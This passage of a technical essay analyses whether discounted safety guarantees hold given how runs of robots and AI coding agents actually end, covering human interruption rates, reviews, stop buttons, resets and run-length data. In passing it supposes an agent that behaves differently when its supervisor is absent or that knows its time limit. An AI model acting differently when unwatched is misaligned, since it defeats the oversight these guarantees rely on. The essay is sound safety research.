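If every dangerous turn stopped early, the real risk would be lower than D(γ). But the study also gives a reason to expect a higher risk than D(γ) in some cases. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications too, and tended to overestimate human involvement. Complex work may therefore run longer with fewer checks, and if it is also more dangerous,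 long runs will contain a disproportionate share of failures.

How a run ends can also depend on who supervises it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, which the study counts as abandoned, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices' sessions were also less likely to succeed overall. A user's expertise can therefore affect both how the work goes and when it ends, so stopping and failure can be related even if neither directly causes the other.

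These studies count endings but don't show whether an ending removed the danger. A user may interrupt an agent just before it deletes the wrong files or just after. Each counts as one interruption, and in either case the user may then tell the agent to continue.

### Testing for a constant rate

Turn lengths can be used to test whether turns end at a constant rate, regardless of why they end. If the rate is constant and half of all turns last longer than 45 seconds, then a quarter last longer than 90 seconds and an eighth last longer than 135 seconds. After ten halvings, only one turn in 1,024 is left, so the 99.9th percentile of turn length should be about ten times the median, whatever the rate.

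In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. If turns ended at a constant rate, the 99.9th percentile would be about 7.5 minutes, and a turn would have less than one chance in a billion billion of lasting 45 minutes. The observed 99.9th percentile in early January was over 45 minutes, six times the predicted length. The median varied between 40 and 55 seconds over the months studied, but even a 55-second median would put the 99.9th percentile at about 9 minutes.

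This matters for faults that take time to appear. Suppose an agent starts making dangerous mistakes after 20 minutes of uninterrupted work. At the constant rate, about one turn in 100 million would last that long, but in January more than one in a thousand did.

The longest turns also changed much faster than the typical ones. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was under 25 minutes in late September 2025, had nearly doubled by early January, and fell somewhat from mid-January, while the median hardly moved throughout. The fall may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

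Newer records show the same pattern. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their own work up to June 2026. They timed each request, from the user's message to the agent's final response. Zheng and colleagues studied 1.42 million tasks over two weeks, covering office work and data analysis as well as programming. About a third of these tasks started automatically, without a message from a user. For the 99th percentile, a constant rate predicts 6.6 times the median:

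| Stretch of work | Median | 99th percentile at a constant rate | Observed 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to a coding agent (Zhu and colleagues) | 38 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 43.9 minutes |
| Task started by a user (Zheng and colleagues) | 21 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
| Task started automatically (Zheng and colleagues) | 7.6 seconds | 50 seconds | 5.1 minutes |

The automatic tasks fit the prediction best, but even their 99th percentile is six times the predicted length. No single γ could produce figures like these, though a mixture of short and long jobs, each with its own constant rate of ending, could.

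Some of the details are less certain than the overall pattern. The data cover only 43 developers, so a few people with unusually long jobs could strongly affect the first row. According to the SyFI Trace Atlas, an online guide to the same data, a request's time runs to the agent's last output before the user's next request, so a job the agent finished looks the same as one the user cut short. The atlas also counts requests that were still open when the records ended, using the last output so far. That can only make those requests look shorter, so it can't explain why the longest ones are so long.

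### A turn is not a run

A turn ends when the agent hands control back to the user, but the work often resumes from the same state. Anthropic's June study found about four turns in a typical Claude Code session. In Zhu and colleagues' data, most sessions contain a single request, but the average is 9.2 and one session in a hundred has 137 or more. Each later request starts from the conversation and files left by the one before, so if the agent misunderstood the project in its first turn, it may still misunderstand it in the tenth.

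Sessions are therefore a better match for runs, though their length depends heavily on how we count pauses. Zhu and colleagues report a median session of 5.1 minutes and a 99th percentile of 206.5 hours, or more than eight days. If sessions ended at a constant rate, that median would put the 99th percentile at 34 minutes. But people account for 92% of total session time, while they read, think or leave the session open overnight. Counting each pause as at most an hour lowers the 99th percentile to 27.2 hours.

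The discount factor applies to steps rather than hours, so it makes more sense to count the agent's actions. The median session in the same data has 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command or editing a file). If a session had the same chance of ending after every tool call, γ would be about 0.973 and one session in a hundred would have more than 166 calls, but the actual 99th percentile is 1,438. Idle time can't explain this gap, because a pause adds no tool calls.

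*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives more evidence about pauses, using 24 hours of records from 35,037 sessions with a coding agent. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, but some lasted overnight. The working environment stayed in place during each pause so that the agent could resume. The paper recommends that software treat "waiting" as a separate state from "running" and "finished". Estimates of a stopping rate need the same distinction, because counting every pause as an ending makes runs look much shorter than they are.

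The risk of failure also depends on the number of runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measured how long OpenAI's employees kept Codex working, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes. On June 11, 2026, the median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. At Zhu and colleagues' average of 4.3 minutes per request, 71 hours would be roughly 1,000 requests, so a risk of one in a thousand per request could mean about one failure a day.

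### Agent accounts on Moltbook

Coding agents usually have a person nearby who gives them work, but on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, humans are meant only to watch. Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) tracked 15,082 accounts over the forum's first 12 days. The paper measured an account's lifespan from its first post or comment to its last.

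The median lifespan was 2.48 minutes, but 40.8% of accounts lasted at least an hour, 23.6% at least 24 hours and 13.1% at least 72 hours. A constant rate that matches the first hour predicts that 0.408^24 of the accounts, or about one in two billion, would last a day. In fact about 3,560 of the 15,082 did. The chance of ending fell sharply with age:

| Time since first action | Share of remaining accounts that lasted to the end of the period | Average chance of ending per hour |
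|---|---|---|
| First hour | 40.8% | 59% |
| 1 to 24 hours | 57.8% | 2.4% |
| 24 to 72 hours | 55.5% | 1.2% |

Some of this comes from the way the study measures lifespan. Almost half of the accounts (46.3%) acted only once, which gives them a lifespan of zero even if the agent behind them kept running. But a constant rate doesn't fit the remaining accounts either. Of those, 76% lasted an hour, so a constant rate would predict that about 0.14% lasted a day, but 44% did.

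The study also treats an account's last recorded action as its end, even if the account was still active when data collection stopped. An account that joined on the final day could not have a recorded lifespan of 72 hours. This is probably one reason the average lifespan fell from 85 hours for the earliest accounts to 0.7 hours for the latest. A standard correction would treat accounts still active at the end of data collection as still running when last seen. This would raise the long-term survival figures and so probably make the drop in the stopping rate even steeper.

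These lifespans may not show how long the agents ran. An agent may stop posting because its owner shut it down, but also because it had nothing more to post or moved on to other work. Price and colleagues also could not tell agents' accounts from those of people or simple scripts. Their figures are good evidence that the rate of leaving the forum is not constant, but weaker evidence about when agents stop running.

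### Agents with no planned end

Some developers now build agents that are never meant to finish. *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, describes agents that run indefinitely but are asleep most of the time. They wake when an event arrives, such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program, do some work, save information about what happened and go back to sleep.

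The guide calls each of these short stretches a run, but the saved information carries over from one to the next. In a safety guarantee, a run lasts from a starting state to a real end, so an always-on agent's run could last for months. If nothing ever ends that run, γ has to be 1, which removes the discount. Somebody will probably replace the agent eventually, but we can't estimate when from the data on short tasks.

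Work that repeats automatically is already common, and much of it repeats quickly. Zheng and colleagues grouped repeated instances of the same automated work and measured the median gap between instances in each group. Groups with a median gap of 30 minutes or less contained 88.3% of these tasks, and the median gap across groups, weighted by their number of tasks, was 5.5 minutes. At that pace, an agent would carry out about 96,000 tasks a year. If each task had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the year would be 62%, even though a typical automatic task lasts less than eight seconds.

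## What must a review, a shutdown or a reset do for the guarantee to hold?

A review, shutdown or reset supports a discounted guarantee only if it ends the run and the chance of the run ending is at least 1−γ at every step, whatever has happened so far. D(γ) for the worst policy is then a valid upper limit on the risk, even if the chance of ending depends on the robot's state. The stop must also be harmless, and the next run must begin from the conditions the guarantee assumes. Even then, a small risk per run can become a large one over a thousand runs.

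### A minimum chance of ending

Suppose that after every possible history, a run that is still going ends at the current step with probability at least 1−γ. This probability can vary with the step, the robot's state and the supervisor's mood.

Take one path that the robot could follow if nobody stopped it, and say that it fails at step n. Let s_k be the chance that the run ends at step k, given that it is still going and given everything that has happened on this path so far. The run lasts until step n with probability

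(1−s_0) × (1−s_1) × … × (1−s_(n−1)) ≤ γ^n,

because each of the n factors is at most γ. This holds for every path, so it also holds on average:

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ E[γ^τ] = D(γ).

Chatterjee and colleagues drew the stopping time separately from the process, and so got an equality. Here the stopping time can depend on the process, which leaves only an upper limit. (If the first chance to stop comes after the first move, the limit is D(γ)/γ.)

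The average in the last line is over what the robot does in runs that continue, which may differ from what its designers intended. For example, a robot might drive faster whenever the supervisor leaves the floor. A model without a supervisor can't represent this habit, but the robot is still following some policy, so a bound that holds for every policy applies to it. For the warehouse robot at γ = 0.99, the worst policy has a discounted failure value of 0.124. Any controller that faces at least a 1% chance of stopping at each step therefore fails in at most 12.4% of runs, if the model's transition probabilities are correct.

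"Every possible history" includes things the staff can't see, such as the hidden fault that crashes half of a fleet at step 300. The minimum has to hold for the faulty robots alone, even if the log for the whole fleet looks good. It also has to hold given whatever the robot knows, so the condition fails for a robot that has read its own time limit.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to have a computer end runs at random with probability 1−γ at each step. People can also end runs for any other reason, since extra stops can only raise the rate. The drawback is that at γ = 0.999, the computer takes a working robot out of service about once every thousand steps.

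### Endings that depend on the robot's state

Another robot degrades more slowly. At each step, it becomes degraded with probability 0.001 if it is normal, and fails with probability 0.0001 if it is already degraded. Once degraded, it never recovers by itself. Runs end with probability 0.001 per step, so γ = 0.999.

A normal robot is about as likely to degrade at the next step as to stop, so half of all runs reach the degraded state. From there, stopping is ten times as likely as failure, so one degraded run in eleven fails. The overall chance of failure is 0.5 × 1/11, or about 4.5%. (This ignores the small chance of two things happening in one step.) Changing only the stopping rate in the degraded state gives very different results:

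| Who stops a degraded robot | Stopping rate when normal | Stopping rate when degraded | Chance of failure before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same random timer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.5% |
| Nobody | 0.001 | 0 | 50% |
| A review that looks for degraded robots | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The second row could describe a robot whose fault also cuts its radio link, so the stop signal never arrives. Such a robot violates the condition and fails eleven times as often as one would expect from D(0.999). The review in the third row meets the condition by a comfortable margin.

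The guarantee can fail even when runs stop at an average rate of 1−γ. Suppose that nobody stops degraded robots, but that a timer stops normal ones at a rate of 0.011 per step. One run in twelve then reaches the degraded state and stays there until it fails, 10,000 steps later on average. Across all runs, there is one stop per thousand steps, as γ = 0.999 requires. But 8.3% of runs fail, not 4.5%, because no run is stopped after the robot degrades.

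Shapley's original games met the right kind of condition, because the chance of stopping at each step was at least some s above zero. Kalogiannis's proof for these games uses the product above. The chance that a game lasts t steps is at most (1−s)^t, so cutting every game off after t steps changes the expected total by at most (1−s)^t × M/s, where M is the largest payment. An engineer can do the same by finding the robot's smallest chance of stopping in any state and setting γ to 1 minus that chance.

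Using the smallest stopping rate for every state is safe, but the resulting limit can be far above the true risk. In the third row of the table, the smallest rate is 0.001, which gives a limit of 4.5% when the true risk is 0.5%. Using a separate discount factor for each state, 0.999 for normal and 0.99 for degraded, gives the true figure, and the calculation is hardly more difficult. Gimbert and Zielonka describe later authors dropping such state-dependent factors as clutter. According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), stopping chances that depend on the state and on the players' actions can be handled much like a single one, as Shapley had already noted.

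A stopping chance of zero in some states causes more trouble, because some runs may then never end. Gimbert and Zielonka allow it in their priority games, so they have to define a separate payoff for plays that never end. If the degraded robot in the second row could not fail, half of all runs would go on forever.

With finitely many states, it is enough for every stopping chance to be positive, because the game then ends with probability 1, as *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) points out. With infinitely many states, a run may go on forever even if every stopping chance is positive. Suppose a supervisor grows more trusting each time nothing goes wrong, and stops a robot with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. Then 29% of runs never end.

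Feng and Guo (2026) rule this out in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*. In their game, the discount factor depends on the state, and play ends when either player stops it or when the system enters a set of failed states. The discount on a payment is the product of the factors for all the states visited before it, so it depends on the path, which the players' choices affect. Because there can be infinitely many states, Feng and Guo require all the factors to stay below a common limit that is itself below 1. The trusting supervisor's factors are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which approach 1, so no such limit exists.

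### A review that lets the run resume

A review that always sends the robot back to work unchanged does not end the run. Suppose an inspector looks at the slowly degrading robot once every 100 steps on average but does nothing, and nothing else can end the run. The robot is certain to fail eventually, just as it would be with no inspector.

The stopping rate is the rate of inspections multiplied by the chance that an inspection ends the run. Suppose again that the timer stops normal robots at a rate of 0.001, and that degraded ones leave the floor only through inspection. If the inspector recognizes every degraded robot, the stopping rate is 0.01 and the chance of failure is 0.5%. If the inspector recognizes one in ten, the stopping rate is 0.001 and the chance of failure is 4.5%, so the guarantee just holds. If the inspector recognizes one in a hundred, the chance of failure is 25%. A safety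 case that relies on reviews therefore needs evidence of both how often reviews happen and how often reviewers catch the problem.

An inspector who cleans the dirty sensor and sends the robot back reduces the risk by changing how the robot moves between states, so the repair belongs in the transition probabilities and not in γ. With repairs at a rate of 0.01 and the random timer running in both states, the chance of failure falls from 4.5% to 0.8%. Without the timer, failure is still certain, but repairs raise the average time to failure from 11,000 steps to 111,000. Modeling the same inspection as both a repair and an ending would count its benefit twice.

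Coding agents raise the same issue. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, so the user can stop it at every step. But approving an action lets the run continue, so approvals add nothing to the stopping rate. Anthropic's February study also found that users let Claude Code act without any manual approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among users with 750 previous sessions.

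The experienced users do interrupt more often, and according to Anthropic they tend to step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting, which is when stopping helps most (third row of the table). But many of these interruptions are corrections, after which the agent presumably carries on from the same files. Under the guarantee, a correction counts as a repair if it fixes the problem and otherwise as a pause.

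A run can also end only in the calculation, while the robot keeps moving. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots by shortening a run's expected future whenever a quantity such as joint torque exceeds its limit. Each pair of state and action has a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, and the discount factor becomes γα. This is never more than γ, so the formula meets the minimum-rate condition everywhere. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, for example, the chance of ending at that step is 10.9%.

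Milosevic and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the end of a run. In one, the robot enters a final state and makes no more decisions. In the other, "virtual termination", it stops earning reward but keeps moving. Virtual termination works well for training. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, its most realistic gait was as realistic as an established method's best, and it took 21 million steps to reach rather than 90 million. In a real warehouse, though, a robot whose run has ended only virtually can still hit someone. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish the model's ending from a physical failure, and they offer no hard guarantee about individual actions.

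### A stop button

Paragraph 4(e) of the EU AI Act's *Article 14* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. It doesn't say how often they must do so. If nobody ever presses the button, the stopping rate is zero and γ is 1.

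A version of this rule will probably apply to the warehouse robot through the European Union's separate law on machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

To get a rate from a button, an engineer has to estimate each thing that must happen before the robot stops. Suppose a supervisor looks at the slowly degrading robot once every 100 steps, recognizes a degraded one half the time, and then presses the button in 90% of cases, and that the button works 99% of the time. The stopping rate in the degraded state is

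0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.0045 per step.

The second of these numbers is probably the weakest, because a supervisor who has watched a robot behave well for months may not notice the dirty sensor. Article 14 addresses this difficulty: overseers should also be able to detect anomalies and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

This supervisor never stops a healthy robot, so the minimum-rate condition fails in the normal state. Every run now reaches the degraded state, but the supervisor ends nearly all of them there, so the risk is only 2.2%, lower than the 4.5% that D(0.999) gives. The minimum-rate condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and an engineer who knows the rate in each state can calculate the risk directly. The result depends on how quickly degraded robots fail. The original warehouse robot fails 200 times as fast once degraded, and an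 inspector who removed only degraded robots let far more runs fail than D(0.99) implied.

The stopping rate can also change while the button stays the same. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may well have been responding sensibly to a better agent. But a stopping rate measured in August would have been out of date by December, and a guarantee that depended on it would have needed a new γ.

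Surveys of safeguards don't provide a stopping rate either. Anthropic found that 80% of the actions agents took through its API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't show how often those safeguards end a run.

### After the shutdown

The proof counts failures only up to the moment the run ends. If a shutdown leads to harm afterwards because of something the system had already started, D(γ) leaves that harm out. For example, a robot that loses power while lifting a pallet may drop it, and a software agent may have scheduled a job that deletes the wrong files overnight.

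With the random timer, 4.5% of the slowly degrading robot's runs fail, 50% stop while it is normal and 45.5% stop while it is degraded. Suppose that cutting the power to a degraded robot makes it drop its load on somebody one time in ten. These accidents add 4.5 percentage points and double the total risk to 9.1%. With the review that looks for degraded robots, the stated risk was 0.5%, but nearly half of all runs end with a power cut in the degraded state, so the true risk is 5.4%, about eleven times as high.

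An engineer can include this harm by changing the equation. Let h(state) be the chance that stopping in a given state causes harm. Then

v(state) = (1−γ) × h(state) + γ × the average v(next state),

with v = 1 after a failure, gives the chance that the run either fails or ends in a harmful stop. Feng and Guo's game has a similar term, since a player who stops the game triggers a payment that depends on the state at that moment. If the engineer knows only that the stopping rate is at least 1−γ, a cruder limit still applies. The total risk is at most D(γ) for the worst policy plus the largest value of h in any state. When h is zero everywhere, as it is if the system always halts in a safe state, the original guarantee is enough.

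Some shutdowns are harmless but slow. If a robot needs k more steps to come to a halt, and behaves during those steps as it would have anyway, its run is in effect k steps longer. Surviving to step n then requires only n−k steps without a stop, so the limit on the risk rises from D(γ) to at most D(γ) × γ^(−k). At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, taking half a second to stop raises the limit by 29%. At γ = 0.999 the increase is only 2.5%, because half a second is a much smaller part of the average run.

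For software, the corresponding problem is an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each of the 25 tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' median coding session independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 18% of such sessions would include at least one irreversible action. Most of these actions, like most emails to customers, would do no harm. But a reversible action can also be dangerous after a shutdown if nobody knows that it needs reversing, as with the overnight deletion job, which is easy to cancel until it runs.

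### What a reset has to restore

A guarantee for one run assumes a particular start state or distribution of start states. It covers the next run only if the reset restores that state or distribution. If the staff switch the slowly degrading robot off and on again without cleaning its sensor, the next run starts in the degraded state, where the discounted failure value is 9.1% instead of 4.5%.

Over many runs, the difference grows:

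| What happens when a run ends | Average number of steps until the first failure |
|---|---|
| The robot restarts in whatever state it was in | 11,000 |
| The random timer ends the run, and the robot restarts as normal | 21,000 |
| The review also looks for degraded robots, and the robot restarts as normal | 111,000 |

In the first row, stopping has no effect on when the robot fails, although the log contains a steady series of separate runs. The last row has the same average as the case where the inspector cleaned the sensor and sent the robot straight back. If the next run begins immediately, the total risk is the same whether a visit is logged as a repair or as the end of one run and the start of another.

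A software agent has more to restore. Restarting it may clear the conversation but leave its notes, edited files, saved passwords and scheduled jobs. Always-on agents are designed to keep such information from one short run to the next.

A bound that covers every policy still applies if notes from an earlier run only make the agent choose different actions, because the agent is then following another policy. But if something left by an earlier run changes what the agent's actions do, the model is wrong. For example, "run the clean-up script" may have been harmless in the original folder, but not after an earlier run rewrote the script. The model then has to include the script in the state, and the guarantee has to hold from every state in which a run could start.

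The starting conditions also include other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared a message board. Restarting one agent would not have removed what the others had posted.

### A thousand runs

Suppose that every ending is real, harmless and followed by a complete reset, and that each run has a 0.001 chance of failure. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is

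1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 0.63.

The total risk is the same as for one unbroken run of a million steps with a constant one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step. To keep the total below 1% across 1,000 runs, the risk per run would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The same formula applies to 1,000 copies of a robot that each do one run on the same afternoon.

Copies are often not independent, because they share software. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an update contains a bug that makes every robot crash, and that they never crash otherwise. Each run still has a 0.1% chance of failure, and the average number of failures among the 1,000 robots is still one. But the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, because if one robot fails, they all do. So if we know only the risk of each run, the tightest upper bound we can guarantee on the chance of at least one failure is the sum of the risks,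 which here is 100%.

A stronger guarantee removes this problem for runs that follow one another. If each run's risk is at most 0.001 whatever happened in the runs before it, the chance of getting through each new run is at least 0.999. Multiplying these chances limits the total risk to 63%, even when the runs influence each other. A complete reset provides this stronger guarantee, and so does a guarantee that holds from every possible start.

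Whether resets lower the total risk depends on how the failure rate changes during a run. The next table covers a million steps of work, split into runs of equal length, for three kinds of system. The first has a constant failure rate of one in a million per step. The second starts each run fresh, and its failure rate rises by two in a billion with each step. The third has a 0.0001 chance of failing when it starts up and is safe for the rest of the run.

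| Length of each run | Number of runs | Constant rate | Rising rate | Risk only at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps | 1 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 steps | 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the failure rate is constant, resets change nothing, because a fresh system is just as likely to fail at the next step as an old one. Resets help when danger builds up during a run, as it does when a sensor gets dirty or an agent's misunderstanding of its task spreads through its files. In the middle column, making runs a tenth as long cuts the expected number of failures by a factor of ten. If most of the danger comes from starting up, resets increase the number of failures.

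Many systems probably have both kinds of danger. When the start-up risk is added to the rising rate, the chance of failure over the million steps is 67% with runs of either 100 or 1,000 steps. The chance is lowest, at 47%, with runs of about 316 steps. Finding that length requires knowing how the failure rate changes with the age of a run, which can't be worked out from a single value of D(γ).

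## What does the guarantee mean when run lengths are not geometric?

Suppose runs still end for reasons unrelated to the system, but the chance of ending is not the same at every step. The runs could be fixed-length shifts, for example, or many short jobs and a few very long ones. The chance of failing during a run then depends on how many runs reach the steps where the system tends to fail. If more runs last that long than γ implies, a system that meets a guarantee of one in a thousand can fail in 5% or even all of its runs.

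### Replacing γ^t with the real run lengths

Let G(t) be the share of runs that would still be going at step t if we ignored failures. Geometric stopping makes G(t) equal to γ^t. The proof that discounting equals random stopping needed this only at the end, so for any other independent stopping time it gives

P(τ ≤ T) = Σ P(τ = n) × G(n) = E[G(τ)].

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) applies the same idea to rewards. It allows any survival function as the discount and derives the equation that the best policy must satisfy. With geometric stopping, the chance of ending is the same at every step, so the best action depends only on the state. With other stopping times, it can also depend on how long the run has lasted.

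To get a limit on the risk from a discounted guarantee, we can compare G(t) with γ^t. Let C be the largest value of G(t)/γ^t at any step. Then G(t) is never more than C × γ^t, so

P(τ ≤ T) = E[G(τ)] ≤ C × E[γ^τ] ≤ C × δ.

C is at least 1, because G(t) and γ^t both equal 1 at step 0. It is exactly 1 if G(t) never exceeds γ^t. For example, if γ = 0.999, half of all runs end before the first move, and the rest end at step 690, then C is 1 and the guarantee holds in full, even though the stopping rate is zero at nearly every step. The rate had to be at least 1−γ at every step when stopping could depend on the robot's state. That requirement goes away when stopping is independent of the state, because early stops can then make up for a later period without any.

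For a fixed shift of H steps, C is γ^(−H), the same factor as in the earlier limit for a fixed number of steps. C is infinite if the ratio G(t)/γ^t grows without limit. Long runs are then more common than under geometric stopping with that γ, by a factor that grows with run length.

The formula is useless when C is infinite, but the risk is still limited because a system can fail only in runs that are still going. The guarantee permits a system that always fails at the first step where γ^t is at most δ, which is step 6,905 for γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001. The real risk of that system is the share of runs that reach that step, which is 100% if every run is a shift of 10,000 steps.

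### Two fleets with the same average

Compare two fleets whose runs both last 1,000 steps on average. In the first, run lengths are geometric, with γ at about 0.999. In the second, 90% of runs are short, averaging 100 steps, and 10% are long, averaging 9,100. Each kind is geometric by itself. The chance of failing during a run depends on how the system fails:

| How the system fails | Geometric fleet | Mixed fleet |
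|---|---|---|
| Always at step 500 | 61% | 10% |
| Always at step 5,000 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Constant rate of one in a million per step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Constant rate of one in a thousand per step | 50% | 17% |
| Rate that rises by two in a billion with each step | 0.2% | 1.2% |

In the mixed fleet, almost no short runs reach step 5,000, but 58% of the long ones do, so 5.8% of all its runs get that far. The geometric fleet has more runs still going until about step 2,600. After that the mixed fleet has more, by a factor of 8.5 at step 5,000 and about 730 at step 10,000. This factor grows without limit, so C is infinite. A system that fails whenever a run reaches step 6,905 meets the guarantee of one in a thousand under geometric run lengths, but it fails in 4.7% of the mixed fleet's runs.

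The third row shows no difference because a small constant failure rate makes every step about equally dangerous. If the rate is p, the chance of failing at step n is p × (1−p)^(n−1), which stays close to p while n is far below 1/p. So

P(τ ≤ T) ≈ p × [G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + …] = p × the average run length.

The sum equals the average run length because a run of T steps is counted once at each of its T steps. Here the risk is one in a million per step times an average of 1,000 steps, or 0.1%, however the run lengths are distributed.

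This shortcut works only when p is small enough that even the long runs are unlikely to fail. When p is one in a thousand, the mixed fleet is much safer per run. A run can fail only once, so making a few runs very long adds little risk once they are nearly certain to fail, and the other 90% must be short to keep the average the same.

When the failure rate changes during a run, the average run length isn't enough to determine the risk. In the last row, late steps are more dangerous than early ones, and the mixed fleet has far more late steps.

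### When only the average is known

An engineer may have an estimate of the average run length but not know how run lengths are distributed. Chatterjee and Doyen (2021), in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time*, study this case for rewards. They point out that discounting assumes a geometric distribution of stopping times, and they instead look for the worst distribution with a given average. Two run lengths are always enough for this worst case, though the longer one may have to grow without limit.

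If a system always fails at step 5,000 and runs last 1,000 steps on average, the risk of failure is highest when 80% of runs stop immediately and 20% stop at step 5,000. The risk is then 20%, compared with 0.7% for geometric run lengths with the same average.

The pattern of run lengths matters much less for the warehouse robot that carries on when degraded, and an engineer who knew the average length could ignore it. With γ = 0.99, the robot's runs average 99 steps and it fails in 12.4% of them. No other independent pattern with the same average can raise this above about 13.2%, because the robot's failure rate is nearly constant after its first few dozen steps.

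The exact worst case is hard to compute in general. Chatterjee and Doyen show that deciding whether it falls below a given threshold is equivalent to the Positivity problem, which asks whether a particular entry is positive in some power of an integer matrix. When they wrote, nobody knew whether any algorithm could always decide this. They also show that an algorithm can approximate the worst case to any desired precision, in time that grows exponentially with the number of states. An approximation is probably enough for safety purposes.

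### Mixed and unknown stopping rates

The mixed fleet could consist of two kinds of warehouse. In one kind, a run ends with a probability of about 0.01 at each step, and in the other, about 0.0001. Run lengths at every site are geometric and the original reading of γ is exact there, but the run lengths in the fleet's combined log have a long tail.

For a fixed policy, the fleet's risk is the average of D(γ) over its runs. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version for rewards. When a stopping rate is drawn at the start of each episode and hidden from the agent, averaging the discount functions gives the same value as averaging the discounted values.

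The averaging has to come last. Here is what happens if an engineer first picks a single γ for the whole mixed fleet and then calculates the risk for the warehouse robot that carries on when degraded:

| Method | Average run it implies | Chance of failure per run |
|---|---|---|
| One γ from the average stopping rate | 111 steps | 13.8% |
| One γ from the average run length | 1,000 steps | 60.4% |
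| Average of D(γ) over the two kinds of run | 1,000 steps | 20.6% |

Only the last figure is right. Using the average stopping rate gives a risk that is too low or, at best, correct. This is because γ^t curves upwards as γ increases, so the average of γ^t over several sites is at least as large as the average γ raised to the power t. A mixture of stopping rates therefore has a longer tail of run lengths than the average rate does. Using the average run length overstates the risk for this robot but understates it for a system that always fails at step 5,000.

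In a small test world, Fedus and colleagues had an agent choose between short paths with small rewards and long paths with larger ones. The agent had a hidden chance of dying at each step, which varied between episodes. Combining estimates for many discount factors gave the value of each path with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried. A safety engineer could similarly calculate D(γ) at each site's γ and weight each result by the site's number of runs. Weighting by hours would give the long runs too much weight, since they are 10% of the mixed fleet's runs but 91% of its working time.

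The policy may be able to infer what kind of site it is at from how long the run has lasted. In the mixed fleet, a robot that is still running at step 1,000 is almost certainly at a site with long runs, and it could behave differently from then on. A bound that covers every policy still holds in this case, because if no policy can exceed D(γ) at each site, then no policy can exceed the average of those limits over the fleet, even if the robot is given its site's stopping rate.

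Sometimes there is only one site, and nobody knows its rate. Suppose the engineer thinks it is about 0.001 per step but could be much lower or higher, and describes this with an exponential distribution whose average is 0.001. Fedus and colleagues show that the expected share of runs still going is then hyperbolic:

G(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.001t).

The chance G(t) that a run is still going at step t is 17% at step 5,000, compared with 0.7% if the ending rate were known to be 0.001. The sum of G(t) over all steps grows without limit, so the average run length is infinite and the shortcut for small constant failure rates no longer works. A system with a failure rate of one in a million per step now has a 0.63% chance of failing during a run, about six times the figure for a known ending rate. The 0.63% is an average over the engineer's uncertainty about the ending rate, but all runs at the site share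 one actual rate.

### What a long tail can hide

As a run in such a fleet gets older, its expected stopping rate falls, even though no site changes its behavior. Runs with high stopping rates tend to end earlier, leaving the ones with low rates. With the engineer's exponential distribution, the formula in Schultheis and colleagues gives an expected rate of 1/(1,000 + t), which drops to a tenth of its original value after 9,000 steps. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of decisions that trade off present and future rewards, describes the same effect as a discount rate that declines with delay when hazards vary widely.

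A few constant rates are often enough to explain a long tail. *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions* (Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda, 2019) studies the waiting times between people's actions, which tend to have long tails. Mixtures of a few exponential distributions, the continuous version of geometric ones, fitted several data sets about as well as the best methods for fitting power laws.

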